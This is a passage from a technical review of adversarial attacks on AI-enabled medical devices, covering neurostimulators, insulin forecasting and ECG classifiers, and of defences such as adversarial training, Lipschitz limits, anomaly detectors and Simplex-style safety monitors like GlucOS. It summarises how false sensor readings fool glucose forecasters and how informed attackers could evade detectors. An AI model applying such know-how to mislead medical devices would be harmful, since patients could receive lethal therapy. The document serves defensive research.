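Missing a burst of stimulation could still be harmful. The study included only eleven patients and looked for a pattern across them, so it can't rule out that a particular burst stopped a particular seizure. Some recordings returned to their usual level within five seconds of stimulation. But seizure activity also sometimes stopped with no recent burst, so one such recording can't establish that the stimulation caused the change.

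Other evidence favours a direct benefit from stimulation. *Effective connectivity relates seizure outcome to electrode placement in responsive neurostimulation* cites a study in which patients whose brain activity quietened more in response to stimulation had a larger reduction in seizures. The paper concludes that stimulation probably works through several mechanisms, some immediate and some slow.

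A randomised trial gives a rough idea of what would happen if an attack withheld every burst of stimulation for a long period. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* reports that all 191 patients received an implant, but the control group's implants gave no stimulation during the blinded phase. Seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% without it. For every 100 seizures before the operation, about 62 remained in the treated group and 83 in the control group, or a third more. The share of patients who counted as responders did not differ between the groups, so the average benefit at that stage was modest.

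The benefit seems to grow with time. In the same trial, the reduction reached 44% after one year and 53% after two, when all patients knew they were receiving stimulation. NeurologyLive (2026) reports a median reduction of 82% after three years in a later study that the FDA required. None of these figures comes from a comparison with a control group, and changes in medication or the loss of patients who did badly could explain part of the improvement. If stimulation caused most of it, a patient who has had the implant for years has more to lose from a long interruption than the trial's control group did, unless the changes in the brain persist without stimulation.

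The evidence suggests that a brief attack on a stimulator is less dangerous, on average, than a brief attack on a defibrillator. But even one extra seizure could be very dangerous if it happened while the person was swimming.

Rao and Rolston (2023), in *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy*, question whether stimulation has to follow a detected event. If it doesn't, some wrongly triggered bursts may do no harm and may even contribute to the treatment. But that argument concerns how doctors should programme the device, and it doesn't show that a patient could safely receive as many bursts as an attacker could trigger.

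### A glucose forecast under attack

An insulin system automatically sets the dose, and its ordinary mistakes begin with errors in the glucose forecast. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, the 2024 study introduced earlier, reported a typical error of about 18 mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and about 32 mg/dL for forecasts 60 minutes ahead. Forecasting further ahead gives the system more time to act, but the forecast is less reliable.

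The team used a neural network that other researchers had published, with about eight weeks of records from each of six people with type 1 diabetes. The imagined attacker could read the records of meals, insulin doses and finger-prick measurements, but could change only the glucose sensor's readings. The attacker didn't know how the network worked.

The team tried to make the network forecast high glucose when the true level was normal or low, so that the patient would receive too much insulin. They tested both of the limits doctors use for "high" glucose, a lower one for when a patient is fasting and a higher one for after a meal.

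| True level | Limit used for "high" | Success, most resistant patient | Success, most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The attack worked less well with the after-meal limit because the forecast had further to rise. The error in the bottom two rows is more dangerous because insulin would lower glucose that was already too low. The team suspects that some patients were more resistant to the attack because their richer records produced a better model, but six patients are too few to test that idea.

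The false sensor readings had to be in the high range, which makes the result less surprising than the percentages suggest. A forecaster that predicts high glucose from high readings is working as designed, and a conventional algorithm might well do the same. The experiment mainly demonstrates the danger of trusting a sensor link that someone else can write to, and is weaker evidence for the special fragility of neural networks described at the start. For one patient with low glucose, the false readings failed to mislead the network in 72% of attempts under the after-meal limit, presumably because the true data on meals and insulin contradicted them.

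The team also tested the attack's effect only on the forecast. They didn't calculate the resulting insulin dose, simulate its effect on the body or send a command to a pump. They assumed, based on known weaknesses, that an attacker could intercept the wireless link, and they altered readings from stored data. The paper warns of a potentially fatal overdose, which is plausible for a system that sets insulin doses directly from the forecast. A system with an independent limit on doses, such as GlucOS, might not deliver the overdose.

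Whether a person could intervene depends on the set-up. In the system the team describes, the app either shows a recommended dose, which the patient injects, or sends it to a pump. The patient can refuse in the first case, but the paper describes no approval step in the second. (The group's later study, discussed at the beginning, has the patient approve each dose.)

### Neural networks in products on sale

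The experiment would matter more if marketed systems already used neural networks to set insulin doses. The team examined 20 FDA-authorised devices with machine learning and listed one, the d-Nav System, as using neural networks to predict insulin doses. They took such details from the manufacturers' summaries for the regulator or from company websites, and made an informed guess where neither source included them, but they didn't mark the d-Nav entry as a guess.

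That makes d-Nav a candidate, though the paper describes it as a dose predictor for patients and practitioners, not a network that commands a pump. According to the paper's descriptions, none of the other 19 devices sets insulin doses through a pump by itself. The Dreamed Advisor Pro app, which inspired the experiment, recommends doses using a method its maker keeps confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the published attack would work on the app.

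### The missing combination

Each of the experiments on heart, brain and insulin systems lacks at least one of the three things needed to show that an adversarial perturbation can harm a patient through an automatic response: a false signal that reaches a real sensor, a trained classifier that accepts it, and a device that delivers the wrong therapy.

| Experiment | Did a false signal pass through real hardware? | Trained classifier? | Did a device deliver therapy? |
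|---|---|---|---|
| Foo Kune and colleagues, cardiac implants | Yes | No | Yes, on a bench |
| Ono and colleagues, heartbeats | Yes, by wire | Yes | No |
| Han and colleagues, heart recordings | No | Yes | No |
| Aminifar, seizure alerts | No | Yes | No |
| Hossen and colleagues, seizure detection | Partly, then rescaled in software | Yes | No |
| Mohammadi and Zarei, seizure detection | No | Yes | No |
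| The 2024 glucose study | No | Yes | No |

The only experiment with real therapy had no trained classifier, and the physical test with a fully trained one, by Ono and colleagues, had little success. The success rates in different rows come from different devices and signals, so multiplying them would not give a valid estimate of the chance of a complete attack. The lack of an experiment combining real therapy with a trained classifier does not prove safety either, partly because such an experiment would be unethical on a patient and implants with trained classifiers are rare or undisclosed.

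Researchers could fill much of the gap without endangering anyone by connecting a complete device to a simulated patient on the bench and recording whether the therapy changes, as *Ghost Talk* did for implants with simpler detectors. Few people work on such questions for brain devices. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) write in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that research on the security of neurotechnology lags far behind the devices' capabilities, although the first paper on the subject appeared about a decade and a half earlier.

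### Real attacks and real injuries

The 2024 glucose study states that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system, but that security breaches of other devices, such as pacemakers, had been reported. However, the news story it cites for the breaches has a headline about a *risk* of hacking that led to the recall of 500,000 pacemakers. A manufacturer can recall a device over a weakness that nobody has yet used against a patient.

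The paper's other example is also a precaution. Former US vice-president Dick Cheney revealed in 2013 that the wireless functions of his heart implant had been turned off for fear that someone might send it a lethal signal. Both cases concern wireless access to the implant, not a false sensor reading that misled a classifier, so neither is an example of harm from an adversarial perturbation.

Ordinary faults, by contrast, have documented harms, such as the serious injuries linked to the recalled insulin pumps. The comparison is some evidence of where patients are being hurt now, but weaker evidence of how often attacks occur, because manufacturers and regulators have channels for reporting a pump that stops, while a sensor attack might be indistinguishable from a malfunction.

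In the defibrillator study by Tateishi and colleagues, two heart-rhythm specialists decided whether each therapy was appropriate, and the study excluded patients whose devices had responded to noise from a lead. If radio interference had caused a device to respond, the specialists would have had little reason to suspect it, and the study would probably have excluded the case as lead noise.

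## Detecting altered inputs and making classifiers harder to mislead

Designers can try to stop an attack before the device responds. They can harden the classifier so that a small change to the input no longer alters its output, or screen out suspicious readings before they reach the classifier. Both approaches work against some attacks, but both can also make the device work less well for patients who are not under attack.

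### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training exposes a classifier to altered inputs while it is still learning. For each training example, the program searches for a small change that makes the model perform badly, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed version. The aim is to choose the model's parameters θ so as to minimise

the average, over all examples, of max loss(θ, x + δ, y), for changes δ no larger than ε,

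where x is the input, y is its correct category and the loss measures how wrong the model is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, explain that the program can only approximate the maximum. The model therefore learns to resist the worst changes the search happened to find, and nobody can guarantee that it will resist others.

Making a classifier harder to mislead often lowers its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Wiedeman and Wang measured clean accuracy on two public collections of heart recordings, one with a single channel and four categories, the other with 12 channels and nine categories. They used ensembles, which average the outputs of several models trained for the same task, and attacked every model in the ensemble with full knowledge of it.

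| Ensemble | 1 channel, clean | 1 channel, weakest attack | 1 channel, stronger attack | 12 channels, clean | 12 channels, weakest attack | 12 channels, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 80.3% | 33.0% | 13.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 58.4% | 40.4% | 21.8% |
| Deliberately dissimilar models | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 24.4% | 8.8% |

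Adversarial training worked well on the single-channel recordings, where it lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point and raised accuracy under the stronger attack by about 50 points. On the 12-channel recordings, it lowered clean accuracy by 22 points and raised accuracy under that attack by only seven or eight. The hardened ensemble misclassified about two in five unaltered 12-channel recordings, and these errors would probably hurt more patients than the attacks it prevented. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the networks were too small to learn the more complicated boundaries that 12 channels require. The study also tested stronger attacks than those in the table, and the strongest reduced the hardened ensembles' accuracy to 9.6% and 0.9%.

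Hardening doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studied a network that helps align a crystal in a particle accelerator. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under attack by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on how much the inputs were changed. It also raised clean accuracy by 0.4%, possibly because training data was scarce and the altered examples served as extra data.

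The protection also depends on which changes the training includes. In *SCAR* (2025), ECG networks trained on noise-like changes also resisted about 90% of attacks that rewrote the shape of the heartbeat. Networks trained only on shape changes resisted just 3% of noise-like attacks. Training on both kinds gave good protection, but accuracy on unaltered ECGs was only 71.2%.

### Models that fail differently

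Averaging several models offers some protection by itself. Under the weakest attack, the ordinary single-channel ensemble misclassified about a third of the recordings, whereas Han and colleagues' attack on a single network succeeded 74% of the time. But stronger attacks exploited weaknesses that the models shared.

Wiedeman and Wang tried two ways of making the models differ. They penalised correlation between the models' internal features during training, and they gave each model a different band of frequencies from the heart signal. The penalty added only about ten minutes to nearly six hours of training per model, and splitting the frequencies added no noticeable time.

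The dissimilar ensembles were no more accurate than the ordinary ones under attack, and they were less accurate in three of the four attack conditions. But they were much better at marking their wrong answers as uncertain, because their models disagreed more often when an attack succeeded. The study scored how reliably they did this, averaged over every possible cut-off for "uncertain". Under the stronger single-channel attack, the score rose from 16 to 68 out of 100.

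Wiedeman and Wang also simulated sending the uncertain recordings to clinicians, but assumed clinicians are always right. No clinician can review a recording in the few seconds before an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock, so its designers still have to decide what the device should do when its classifier is uncertain.

### A limit on how fast the output can change

Adversarial training leaves open how large a change a classifier can withstand. A Lipschitz limit can answer that question. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

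|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|,

which means that the output never changes by more than L times as much as the input. Suppose a glucose forecast can move by at most 1 mg/dL for each 1 mg/dL change in the sensor reading, and the pump suspends delivery when the forecast is 80 or less. If the forecast is 110, a false reading less than 30 mg/dL away from the true one can't stop the pump.

Most classifiers compute a score for each category and choose the highest. If the highest score is s₁ and the next is s₂, the category can't change unless the input moves by at least

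r = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L),

measured as a straight-line distance. The scores come from a single run of the network, so the device could compute this safe distance for every reading. Other guarantees cost more. Checking every possible small change exactly takes too long for a large network, and a method that adds random noise and takes a majority vote has to run the network many times for a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

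An ordinary network usually has a Lipschitz constant too, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a simple upper estimate, so ten layers that can each double a change give an L of 1,024 and a safe distance close to zero. Engineers therefore have to build the limit into the layers and train the network to keep its scores far apart. Brau and colleagues add that the attention layers in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have no Lipschitz constant in their standard form.

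The guarantee covers stability, not correctness. If the classifier mislabels a heartbeat, the certificate shows only that all similar heartbeats will get the same wrong label. The guarantee also doesn't cover large changes, so it offers little protection from an attacker who can write any value into a glucose sensor's data. A designer can't simply make L tiny, because the forecast has to move when the patient's glucose really falls.

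*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) combines adversarial training, a method that suppresses easily disturbed features, and a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much a small change in the input can alter the classifier's output. Accuracy on unaltered inputs was 92.4% for single heartbeats in five categories and 84.9% for longer recordings in nine. Under the main attack on the heartbeats, accuracy stayed above 85% at the four lowest strengths, then dropped to 53.3% and finally to 23.2% as the attack grew stronger.

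The abstract reports a much better figure, 91.03%, for the heartbeats under attack. This is a composite score, clean accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy over the range of attacks. The published accuracies give an average of about 66% and a product of about 61%, so it's unclear where the 91.03% comes from.

The results for the longer recordings also need caution, because accuracy under the main attack probably overstates the network's robustness. That attack left accuracy at 84.9% when the permitted change was small, but a different attack with the same size limit reduced it to 61.3%.

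In this network, the Lipschitz limit applies only to the final stage. The earlier layers, which turn the heartbeat into features, have no known limit, so the formula above gives no guarantee for the heart signal itself. The loss in clean accuracy is also uncertain, because the paper's tables don't include an unprotected version for comparison. Chen and colleagues cite other networks that reached 98% to 99% accuracy in five categories on the same database, so the loss may be six or seven points, although those studies may have prepared the data differently.

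### Detectors trained on selected patients

An anomaly detector screens the classifier's inputs without changing the classifier. Its recall is the share of altered readings that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged readings that are actually altered.

In *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), Elnawawy and colleagues trained a detector on records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes and tested it on falsely raised glucose readings. It caught more of them for a patient whose glucose was usually in the normal range than for one whose glucose was often high. A false high reading doesn't stand out among many real high readings, so the patient with poorly controlled glucose gets less protection.

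As a remedy, the team trained the detector only on the patients whom the attack affected least. They simulated the attack on each patient's records and gave each false forecast a risk score, with more weight on the most dangerous errors, such as forecasting high glucose when it is really low. They chose the weights themselves because they had no access to medical specialists. They then grouped the patients by these scores, which left three of the 12 for training.

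They tried this with three detectors. kNN compares a reading with the most similar earlier ones, a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around normal data, and MAD-GAN is a neural network that learns how several signals vary together over time. Training on the selected patients instead of all patients raised recall by 27.5% for kNN and 16.8% for the one-class SVM. It lowered precision by 5% for kNN and raised it by 7.5% for the one-class SVM. MAD-GAN caught every altered reading either way, but training it on the selected patients took only a quarter of the data.

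That study used one attack and one small group of patients. ROAST, the 2026 successor by Elnawawy and colleagues, adds data from about 13,000 hospital patients for predicting death and about 40,000 for predicting sepsis. It also trains the detector on some altered readings, because a detector trained only on the most regular patients may classify too much as abnormal. Recall rose by an average of 16.2% against black-box attacks and 3.93% against white-box attacks. These are relative increases, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 would count as 16%.

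One result accounts for much of the black-box average. Recall for the one-class SVM on the mortality data rose by 89.8%, while the average gain across the other eight combinations of detector and data set was about 7%. In the white-box tests, the average gain was 9.9% for kNN, 1.9% for the one-class SVM and zero for MAD-GAN.

Precision held up in eight of the nine black-box experiments and fell by about 5% in the other, which used kNN on the diabetes data. Under the white-box attack, the result depended heavily on the detector. kNN's precision dropped from 0.60 to 0.39, so for every ten genuine alarms it raised about seven false ones before the change and about 15 afterwards. The one-class SVM stayed at 0.54 and MAD-GAN at almost 1.

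The false alarm rates in these experiments would be hard to tolerate in practice. The team set the kNN and one-class detectors to treat about half of their training data as anomalous. This suits training sets in which half the readings are altered, but the team kept the same setting for the comparison detectors, which trained only on normal data. Those detectors would flag about half of the normal readings in their training data. If the test data was also half altered, the one-class SVM's precision of 0.54 is little better than the 0.5 expected from flagging readings at random.

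Leaving the more vulnerable patients out of training didn't reduce their protection. In a wider comparison, average recall for these patients across all data sets, attacks and detectors rose from 0.65 to 0.71, almost the same as for other patients, but the detectors still missed nearly three in ten altered readings.

### Comparing one signal with another

Many false readings look normal alone but don't fit the patient's other signals. If a monitor reports that blood oxygen has collapsed while breathing and heart rate remain steady, the oxygen sensor may be wrong. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) describes a detector that compares six signals with each other and each signal with its own recent values. A final filter uses known physiological limits to cancel alarms it classifies as false.

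They tested it on two collections of intensive care records and on data from 15 healthy people wearing sensors. No public data set contains real attacks on such devices, so they simulated attacks by altering the recordings. The table shows results for the smallest alterations, which are the hardest to detect.

| Data | Sensitivity (recall) | Precision | Sensitivity of the best earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
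| Intensive care, vital signs | 73.3% | 87.6% | 65.6% |
| Intensive care, continuous signals | 72.5% | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Wearable sensors | 68.2% | 84.4% | 60.8% |

In a separate test with several kinds of alteration, the detector's sensitivity was 79.4% when it looked only at changes over time and 88.6% when it also compared the signals with each other. The final filter raised precision by about four percentage points. It can only cancel alarms, so it can't improve sensitivity, and the tiny increase in sensitivity that the paper reports must come from variation between runs.

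The precision figures depend on how common the alterations were. In the published procedure, a new alteration has a 5% chance of starting at each unaltered time step, and the detector examines windows of 15 steps, so more than half of the windows contain an alteration. If exactly half did, the first row of the table would mean that the detector flagged about 10% of the unaltered windows. At that rate, if only one window in 1,000 were altered, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

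Hasan and colleagues also trained and tested the detector on the same four types of alteration, and they altered only one signal at a time. The results don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar type of alteration or several false signals that are consistent with each other.

A separate sensor can provide stronger evidence, particularly if an attacker can't reach it. A heart in ventricular fibrillation barely pumps blood, so measuring blood flow can help confirm the electrodes' readings. *Quantification of Electromechanical Coupling to Prevent Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* tested this idea in 50 patients while they were having defibrillators implanted, when doctors deliberately induced fibrillation. A laser sensor measured blood flow, and the researchers also simulated a broken lead and the double counting of heartbeats. The study compared three methods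 of processing the signal, and only the one that timed the blood flow against the electrical heartbeat clearly separated a normal rhythm from fibrillation.

The extra sensor gives the system a new way to fail. Earlier methods sometimes mistook noise for blood flow, which could make a defibrillator withhold a shock from a patient whose heart had stopped pumping. Two sensors also give less protection if the same interference affects both, or if their readings travel over the same insecure link.

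### An attacker who knows about the detector

The main objection to the ROAST results is that the simulated attacker doesn't know the detector exists. "White-box" in that paper means only that the attacker knows the forecasting model. Hasan and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with no access to their detector.

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector chooses false readings for their effect on the forecast, and the measured recall is the share of those readings that happen to be odd enough for the detector to flag. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose different readings. There is no reason to expect the same recall on those, and it may be lower.

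Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tested whether a detector prepared with one attack would recognise three others, and on average it did, but none of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector. Against the attack that was hardest to detect, ROAST's average recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of detectors trained on all patients with similar altered examples.

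*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that a detector can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Suppose a detector either flags or correctly classifies every version of an input changed by up to some distance ε, and someone alters the input by at most ε/2. A program could search everything within ε/2 of the altered input for a version that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original input is within range and the detector accepts it. Any version the search finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector must classify it correctly.

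The detector and the search therefore form a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2. The search would take far too long to be practical, but the argument is a useful check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Many of these detectors failed completely in later tests.

MAD-GAN's nearly perfect scores should be read with this in mind. They are believable for particular attacks by someone unaware of the detector. If they held for every possible small change, the classifier would have to be extraordinarily robust, which Elnawawy and colleagues don't claim.

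Detectors are still useful despite the theorem. A sensor that the attacker can't alter gives the system new information, which makes both detection and classification easier. The examples in the NIST taxonomy suggest that many real attackers use simple methods. A detector can also catch loose electrodes and failing sensors, which don't adapt to it. The published recall figures are reasonable evidence of how well detectors catch careless attackers and some faults, but they don't justify promising that a device will notice a well-informed attack.

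### After a reading has been flagged

A detector protects people only if the system acts on its alarm. In the system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the patient may review a flagged reading or the sensor may measure again. Every possible response carries a risk, whether the alarm is correct or false.

| Reaction | Risk if the reading was true | Risk if the reading was false |
|---|---|---|
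| Use the reading anyway | None from the flag | The device acts on false data |
| Discard the reading | The device misses a real emergency | The device has no current reading |
| Measure again | Treatment comes late | The same false value returns |
| Ask the patient | The patient rejects a true reading, or sleeps through the question | The patient accepts a plausible false value |
| Stop treatment | The patient goes without needed treatment | The attacker may have wanted treatment to stop |

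Acting on a bad signal can be disastrous. Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues (2021), in *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!*, describe a 19-year-old who came to an emergency department after eight shocks in one day. The implanted defibrillator then mistook electrical noise for ventricular fibrillation again and delivered two more shocks, which caused real fibrillation, and the patient needed further shocks to survive. Nobody had attacked the device, but it could have prevented the emergency by withholding the shocks and sounding an alarm about the noise.

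The same alarm during real fibrillation could be fatal. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* warns that setting a defibrillator's checks more aggressively to prevent unneeded shocks raises the risk of withholding a needed one. A detector that can block a shock is another such check, so its false alarms can also cause the defibrillator to withhold a needed shock.

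Repeating a measurement helps with brief noise but less with a continuing attack, because a second reading over the same link may be just as false. A finger-prick test would give a person with diabetes an independent measurement, but only if they are awake and willing to do it.

In the 2025 study, Elnawawy and colleagues prioritize high recall because they consider missed attacks deadlier than false alarms, which may only make a system unavailable. That may be right for an app that recommends doses, but it is less convincing for a pump that stops delivering insulin, as the injuries in the Tandem Mobi recall suggest. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about three false alarms daily. If each one stopped the insulin for half an hour, the patient would miss nearly an hour and a half of delivery a day.

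Frequent alarms also make people less reliable as a check on the system. The ROAST paper cites evidence that false alarms are associated with slower responses to later alarms that need action. An attacker might cause false alarms on purpose to make clinicians stop trusting a monitor, and Hasan and colleagues include this attack in their threat model.

How a device should react to a suspicious input depends on the treatment. An insulin pump might discard one doubtful reading and briefly continue at the patient's usual background rate, since glucose changes over minutes, but a defibrillator can't wait that long. A device can also limit or override an unsafe command, which doesn't require the detector to be right about the input.

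Levine (2002) wrote in *Arrhythmia Diagnosis Following an ICD Shock* that many physicians at first used a defibrillator's rhythm checks only for monitoring, because they would rather give unnecessary therapy than withhold needed therapy. They could adjust the settings after reviewing one or more episodes the device had recorded. Running an anomaly detector for monitoring only would similarly show how often it raises false alarms for a particular patient before it can interrupt treatment. However, the detector wouldn't protect the patient during this period, and its false alarm rate wouldn't indicate how many attacks it would miss.

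## Limiting what the automatic response can do

Because a classifier will sometimes be wrong, designers can also limit what the machine does in response to its output. In this design, a complex model only proposes an action. A simple, trusted safety monitor checks the proposal and can reduce or replace it before it reaches the pump or the brakes. The monitor doesn't have to recognise an attack, because an overdose is just as harmful when a software bug or an ordinary forecasting error causes it.

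### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this sort is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. The architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and updating them while the machines were running.

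The monitor only has to work out where a command would take the system and whether the safe controller could still recover from there. It doesn't need to judge whether the command is a good one. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at 30 mph and its safe controller can brake at 6 m/s². The car needs 15 metres to stop, so the monitor can leave the complex controller in control until the car is almost that close. If the safe controller can brake only at 3.4 m/s², the car needs about 26 metres, and the monitor has to intervene much sooner.

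A weak backup therefore restricts the complex controller even when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by giving the monitor several safe controllers to choose from, depending on the situation. The design kept a path-following robot safe despite injected faults in a series of tests that ended on physical hardware.

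Simplex began as a protection against faulty software. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended it to security after the Stuxnet worm showed that outsiders could attack systems that control physical machinery. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the last layer of protection in a scheme for vehicles, drones and robots that contain large AI models.

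A second copy of the complex controller would make a poor backup, because an altered image that fools one network will also fool an identical one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies tend to share design faults, especially when they contain trained models, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap.

### How GlucOS limits a dosing model

*GlucOS* applies the idea to insulin. It starts from the observation that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because the amount depends on what the person eats, but differ in when they deliver it. Injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, so a model that anticipates a meal can do better than one that waits for glucose to rise. GlucOS lets a complex model deliver insulin early but limits how far ahead it can get.

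The software repeats the same steps every five minutes:

1. It receives a new glucose reading.
2. A predictive model, which is a neural network, estimates what glucose will do next and proposes a delivery rate.
3. A much simpler reactive model proposes its own rate, using only the measured glucose and the insulin that the person has received but not yet used.
4. The software adds up how far delivery has departed from the reactive model's proposals over the past three hours.
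5. If the total is within an allowance, the pump follows the predictive model. If not, the software cuts the command down until it fits.

The allowance equals three hours of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating because the body keeps releasing glucose. For overdoses, the rule is roughly

(d₁ − s₁) + (d₂ − s₂) + … + (d₃₆ − s₃₆) ≤ 3b,

where each d is the insulin delivered in one five-minute step, each s is what the reactive model would have delivered, and b is the background insulin for one hour.

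If a person needs one unit of insulin an hour and a faulty model delivers ten, the excess is nine units an hour and reaches the three-unit cap in 20 minutes. Without the cap, it would reach 27 units after three hours. If a predicted meal never comes, the body's own glucose production should use up the three extra units over the next three hours. The person's glucose may still fall too low, but the cap limits how far.

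The neural network sits outside the trusted part of the software, so users can replace it without weakening the cap. The trusted part is deliberately simple. Its core dosing function has 25 lines of code, while the same function in OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, has 1,192. The developers also wrote mathematical proofs that the critical code is correct, and found nine bugs while doing so. The core algorithms were sound, and the bugs were in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings, but affected the core in subtle ways.

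After the software has chosen a dose, GlucOS also checks every delivery message sent to the pump against the command it issued, and hands control to the user if a message has been added, changed or dropped. If the dropped message was an instruction to cancel a dose, GlucOS sends the cancellation itself before handing over control.

The other check compares the person's glucose with the calculated effect of the insulin. When glucose falls faster than expected, the software slightly raises its glucose target if the difference is less than 30 mg/dL per hour, and stops the insulin if it is 30 or more. If the difference stays that large for more than two hours, the software alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. This check can catch problems that no cap on the model would prevent, such as a pump that delivers insulin straight into a vein.

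### Ten times too much insulin

The cap was tested on 21 virtual patients. With a sound predictive model and no cap, glucose stayed in the healthy range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, for 88.44% of the time. Still without the cap, a malicious model that multiplied every dose by ten reduced time in range to 0%, and glucose was too low throughout. With the cap, the same malicious model reduced time in range only to 78.22%, which still meets the American Diabetes Association's recommendation of at least 70%. The cap gave similar protection against a model that delivered too little insulin.

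The reactive model alone achieved 82.48%, so patients with a malicious model and a cap did about four points worse than they would have with no complex model. The average also combines low and high glucose, although low glucose is the more urgent danger. According to *GlucOS*, too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days.

For a sound model, the cap cost 1.6 points on average, but the cost varied by age.

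| Age group | Time in range, reactive model alone | Gain from the predictive model, no cap | Gain from the predictive model, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 5.24 points | 4.63 points |
| Adolescents | 81.98% | 3.25 points | 0.40 points |
| Children | 77.31% | 9.29 points | 8.11 points |

Adults and children kept most of the benefit of the predictive model, but adolescents lost nearly all of it. For adolescents, the reactive model alone would have been almost as good, and using it alone would have prevented a malicious model from controlling the response.

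### Seven users, one automated pump

Seven people have used GlucOS, but six used only its warnings of low glucose. The seventh began using it for automated dosing in November 2023. During one week with the predictive model, this person's glucose never fell too low and was in range 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% under the reactive model. Nobody attacked the pump, and one person's results over one week can't establish that the system is safe for others.

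During the same week, the two models issued identical commands 33.0% of the time. The pump followed the predictive model for another 39.9% and the reactive model for the remaining 27.1%, so GlucOS's safeguards overrode the predictive model more than a quarter of the time with no attack under way. A tighter cap would limit an attack further but would override a sound model more often.

Over 90 days, the user's glucose also failed the check on the body's response 9.0% of the time. If the software stopped the insulin whenever that happened, as the design prescribes, delivery was off for about two hours a day. No failure lasted the two hours needed to trigger manual dosing. In the one week that the developers reviewed with the user, exercise caused all five of the longer failures. Exercise lowers glucose without insulin, so stopping delivery was probably the right reaction.

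### When the glucose reading is false

The main weakness of GlucOS as a defence against sensor attacks is its assumption that nobody tampers with the glucose sensor. The software sets the cap relative to the reactive model's dose, which is calculated from the sensor's readings. If a reading is falsely high, the reactive model also recommends more insulin, which raises the cap. The low-glucose warnings and the check on the body's response rely on the same readings.

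The 78.22% figure therefore applies to a malicious model paired with an accurate sensor. GlucOS might still limit an overdose that began with a false reading, but these simulations don't show by how much. The cap should work better if someone misleads the predictive model through the user's food, because the reactive model still receives true readings.

Other limits don't use the reading at all.

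| Limit | Does it use the glucose reading? | Effect of a falsely high reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cap relative to the reactive model | Yes | The cap allows more insulin |
| Suspension when glucose is low | Yes | Delivery continues when it should stop |
| Fixed maximum delivery rate | No | The limit still holds |
| Fixed maximum total over several hours | No | The limit still holds |
| Check of messages to the pump | No | The check works, but passes a wrong dose |

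A maximum rate still allows the total to grow over time. A pump limited to four units an hour can deliver 12 units in three hours unless a separate limit stops it at, say, six. The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices gives maximum rate and maximum total as examples of what a manufacturer should describe when its device delivers a drug.

Fixed limits are hard for an attacker to change, but they are crude. They must allow the largest dose a person legitimately needs, perhaps after a big meal, and that dose may be far too much for the same person at night. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) injected faults into simulations of OpenAPS, which has a built-in maximum, in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Glucose still reached hazardous levels in 33.9% of the runs. This share ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across ten virtual patients, so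 a maximum that protects one person may do little for another.

A designer can combine the two approaches by using a tight limit that adjusts to the patient's measured needs and a looser, fixed limit. The fixed limit then caps the overdose that a false reading can cause.

### Monitors that predict harm

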